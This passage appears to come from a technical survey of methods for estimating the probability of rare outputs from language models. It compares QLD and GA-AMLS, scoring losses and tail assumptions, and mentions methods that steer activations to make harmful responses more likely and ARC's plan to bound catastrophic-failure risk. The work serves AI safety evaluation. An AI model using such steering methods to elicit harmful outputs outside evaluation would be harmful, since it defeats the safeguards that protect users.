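Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested QLD and the two search methods on the same models, distributions and range of probabilities. They objected to Wu and Hilton's adjustment of the estimates before scoring, because choosing its constants requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The adjustment can also hide failures by turning an estimate of zero into a reasonable positive number.

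Their replacement, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, stays finite when the estimate is zero:

$$q^{\alpha-2}\int_q^{\hat q} \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt .$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ limits the penalty for an estimate of zero, and $\alpha$ controls how heavily the loss penalises overestimates relative to underestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$ it penalises both about equally, and a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3. At $\alpha = 2$ the loss is nearly the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises underestimates more.

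Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results, and introduced a new method called Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). This method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Start with 2,000 whitened activations from real inputs, and score each by how far the target's logit is above or below the best competing logit.
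2. Set a threshold that about 40 percent of the activations pass. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of those that passed.
3. Move the copies in many small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold. The steps follow a distribution chosen to resemble real whitened activations.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the target's logit is the largest. The estimate is the product of the fractions that passed.

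If 40 percent pass each time, about 23 rounds are enough to reach a probability of $10^{-9}$. The table shows the average loss over the eight input distributions, where lower is better.

| Model | Penalty | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | Balanced ($\alpha = 1.5$) | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | Balanced | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | Balanced | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
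| 1 layer | Underestimates cost more ($\alpha = 2$) | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | Underestimates cost more | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | Underestimates cost more | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The search methods, which ranked first in 2024, came last because they often found no input that produced the target and returned zero. This ranking may underrate them, since a failed search justifies reporting a small probability rather than exactly zero, and the penalty for reporting zero depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$.

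None of the methods is accurate. With the balanced penalty, a method would get a loss of 17 if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110, and a loss of 67 if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 1,300. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which helps it when underestimates are penalized more heavily. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token.

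QLD's overestimates suggest that the dependence between $a$ and $b$ in these models often resembles the last row of the earlier table. For instance, large values of $a$ might usually occur with values of $b$ that favour a competing token. QLD would then combine values of $a$ and $b$ that no real input produces together. Parulekar and Liu attribute the bias to the independence assumption in general and do not test this explanation.

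With the balanced penalty, GA-AMLS did better than QLD in all three models for tokens with probabilities below about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Above that, QLD did better in the two- and four-layer models. The reference probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in $2^{32}$ samples. But GA-AMLS still had the lower loss for tokens that appeared between 50 and 200 times. GA-AMLS is much slower than QLD, with an estimate in the two-layer model taking 408 seconds instead of 1.3.

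### How much the assumed tail matters

GA-AMLS assumes a distribution for whitened activations, so it can be used to test a Gaussian directly against alternatives. Parulekar and Liu normally used a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom for each coordinate, which resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails. Fewer degrees of freedom make the tails heavier. Parulekar and Liu varied the tails for 12 target tokens from each of three input distributions in the two-layer model, and counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low.

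On hexadecimal text, none of the 12 estimates was that low with three degrees of freedom, one was with five, six were with ten, and eleven were with a Gaussian. The choice of tail made little difference on the other two input distributions, English words and Python code. So a Gaussian tail is not always a bad approximation, but the mean and covariance can't be used to tell when it is bad, because whitening makes them the same in every case.

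The standard version of GA-AMLS also treats the whitened coordinates as independent, so it has the same problem as QLD. When Parulekar and Liu instead used a Student-t distribution, whose coordinates are uncorrelated but tend to be extreme together (as in the middle row of the earlier table), the one remaining severe underestimate on hexadecimal text disappeared. This is weak evidence because it concerns only one token, but the estimate changed in the direction we would expect if the actual whitened coordinates also tend to be extreme together.

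### Longer outputs and events that are hard to find

All of these tests use small models, unnatural inputs and a single output token. Newer methods estimate the probability of whole responses, usually with better sampling methods. Angell and colleagues change a model's activations to make harmful responses more likely, then correct for the change with importance sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also applies rare-event sampling to complete responses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but uses the model's internal representations to repeatedly shift effort towards partial responses that seem likely to end in the rare event. It reports better efficiency and reliability than direct sampling on both small and large models.

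These methods do not have to assume that activations are Gaussian or that their parts are independent, but they need a signal to guide them towards the event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that such a signal is difficult to learn from examples, because an event with probability $\mu$ appears only about once in $1/\mu$ ordinary samples.

Sometimes no practical search can find an input that produces a rare output. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into an apparently random string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular string is infeasible, but treating the bits as random and independent gives a sensible estimate of $2^{-256}$ for that string's probability. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the organisation's long-term plan is to estimate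 a model's chance of catastrophic failure from its internal structure, without needing an example of failure, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

Such a plan depends on knowing when it is safe to assume independence. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a catastrophe that requires 20 features to be active at once, each with a firing rate of one in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is $10^{-40}$. But suppose all 20 are active together on one input in 10,000, and at most one is active on every other input. Each pair is then active together on exactly one input in 10,000, the same rate as under independence, so every covariance between them is zero. Yet the catastrophe is $10^{36}$ times more likely than the estimate that assumes independence.
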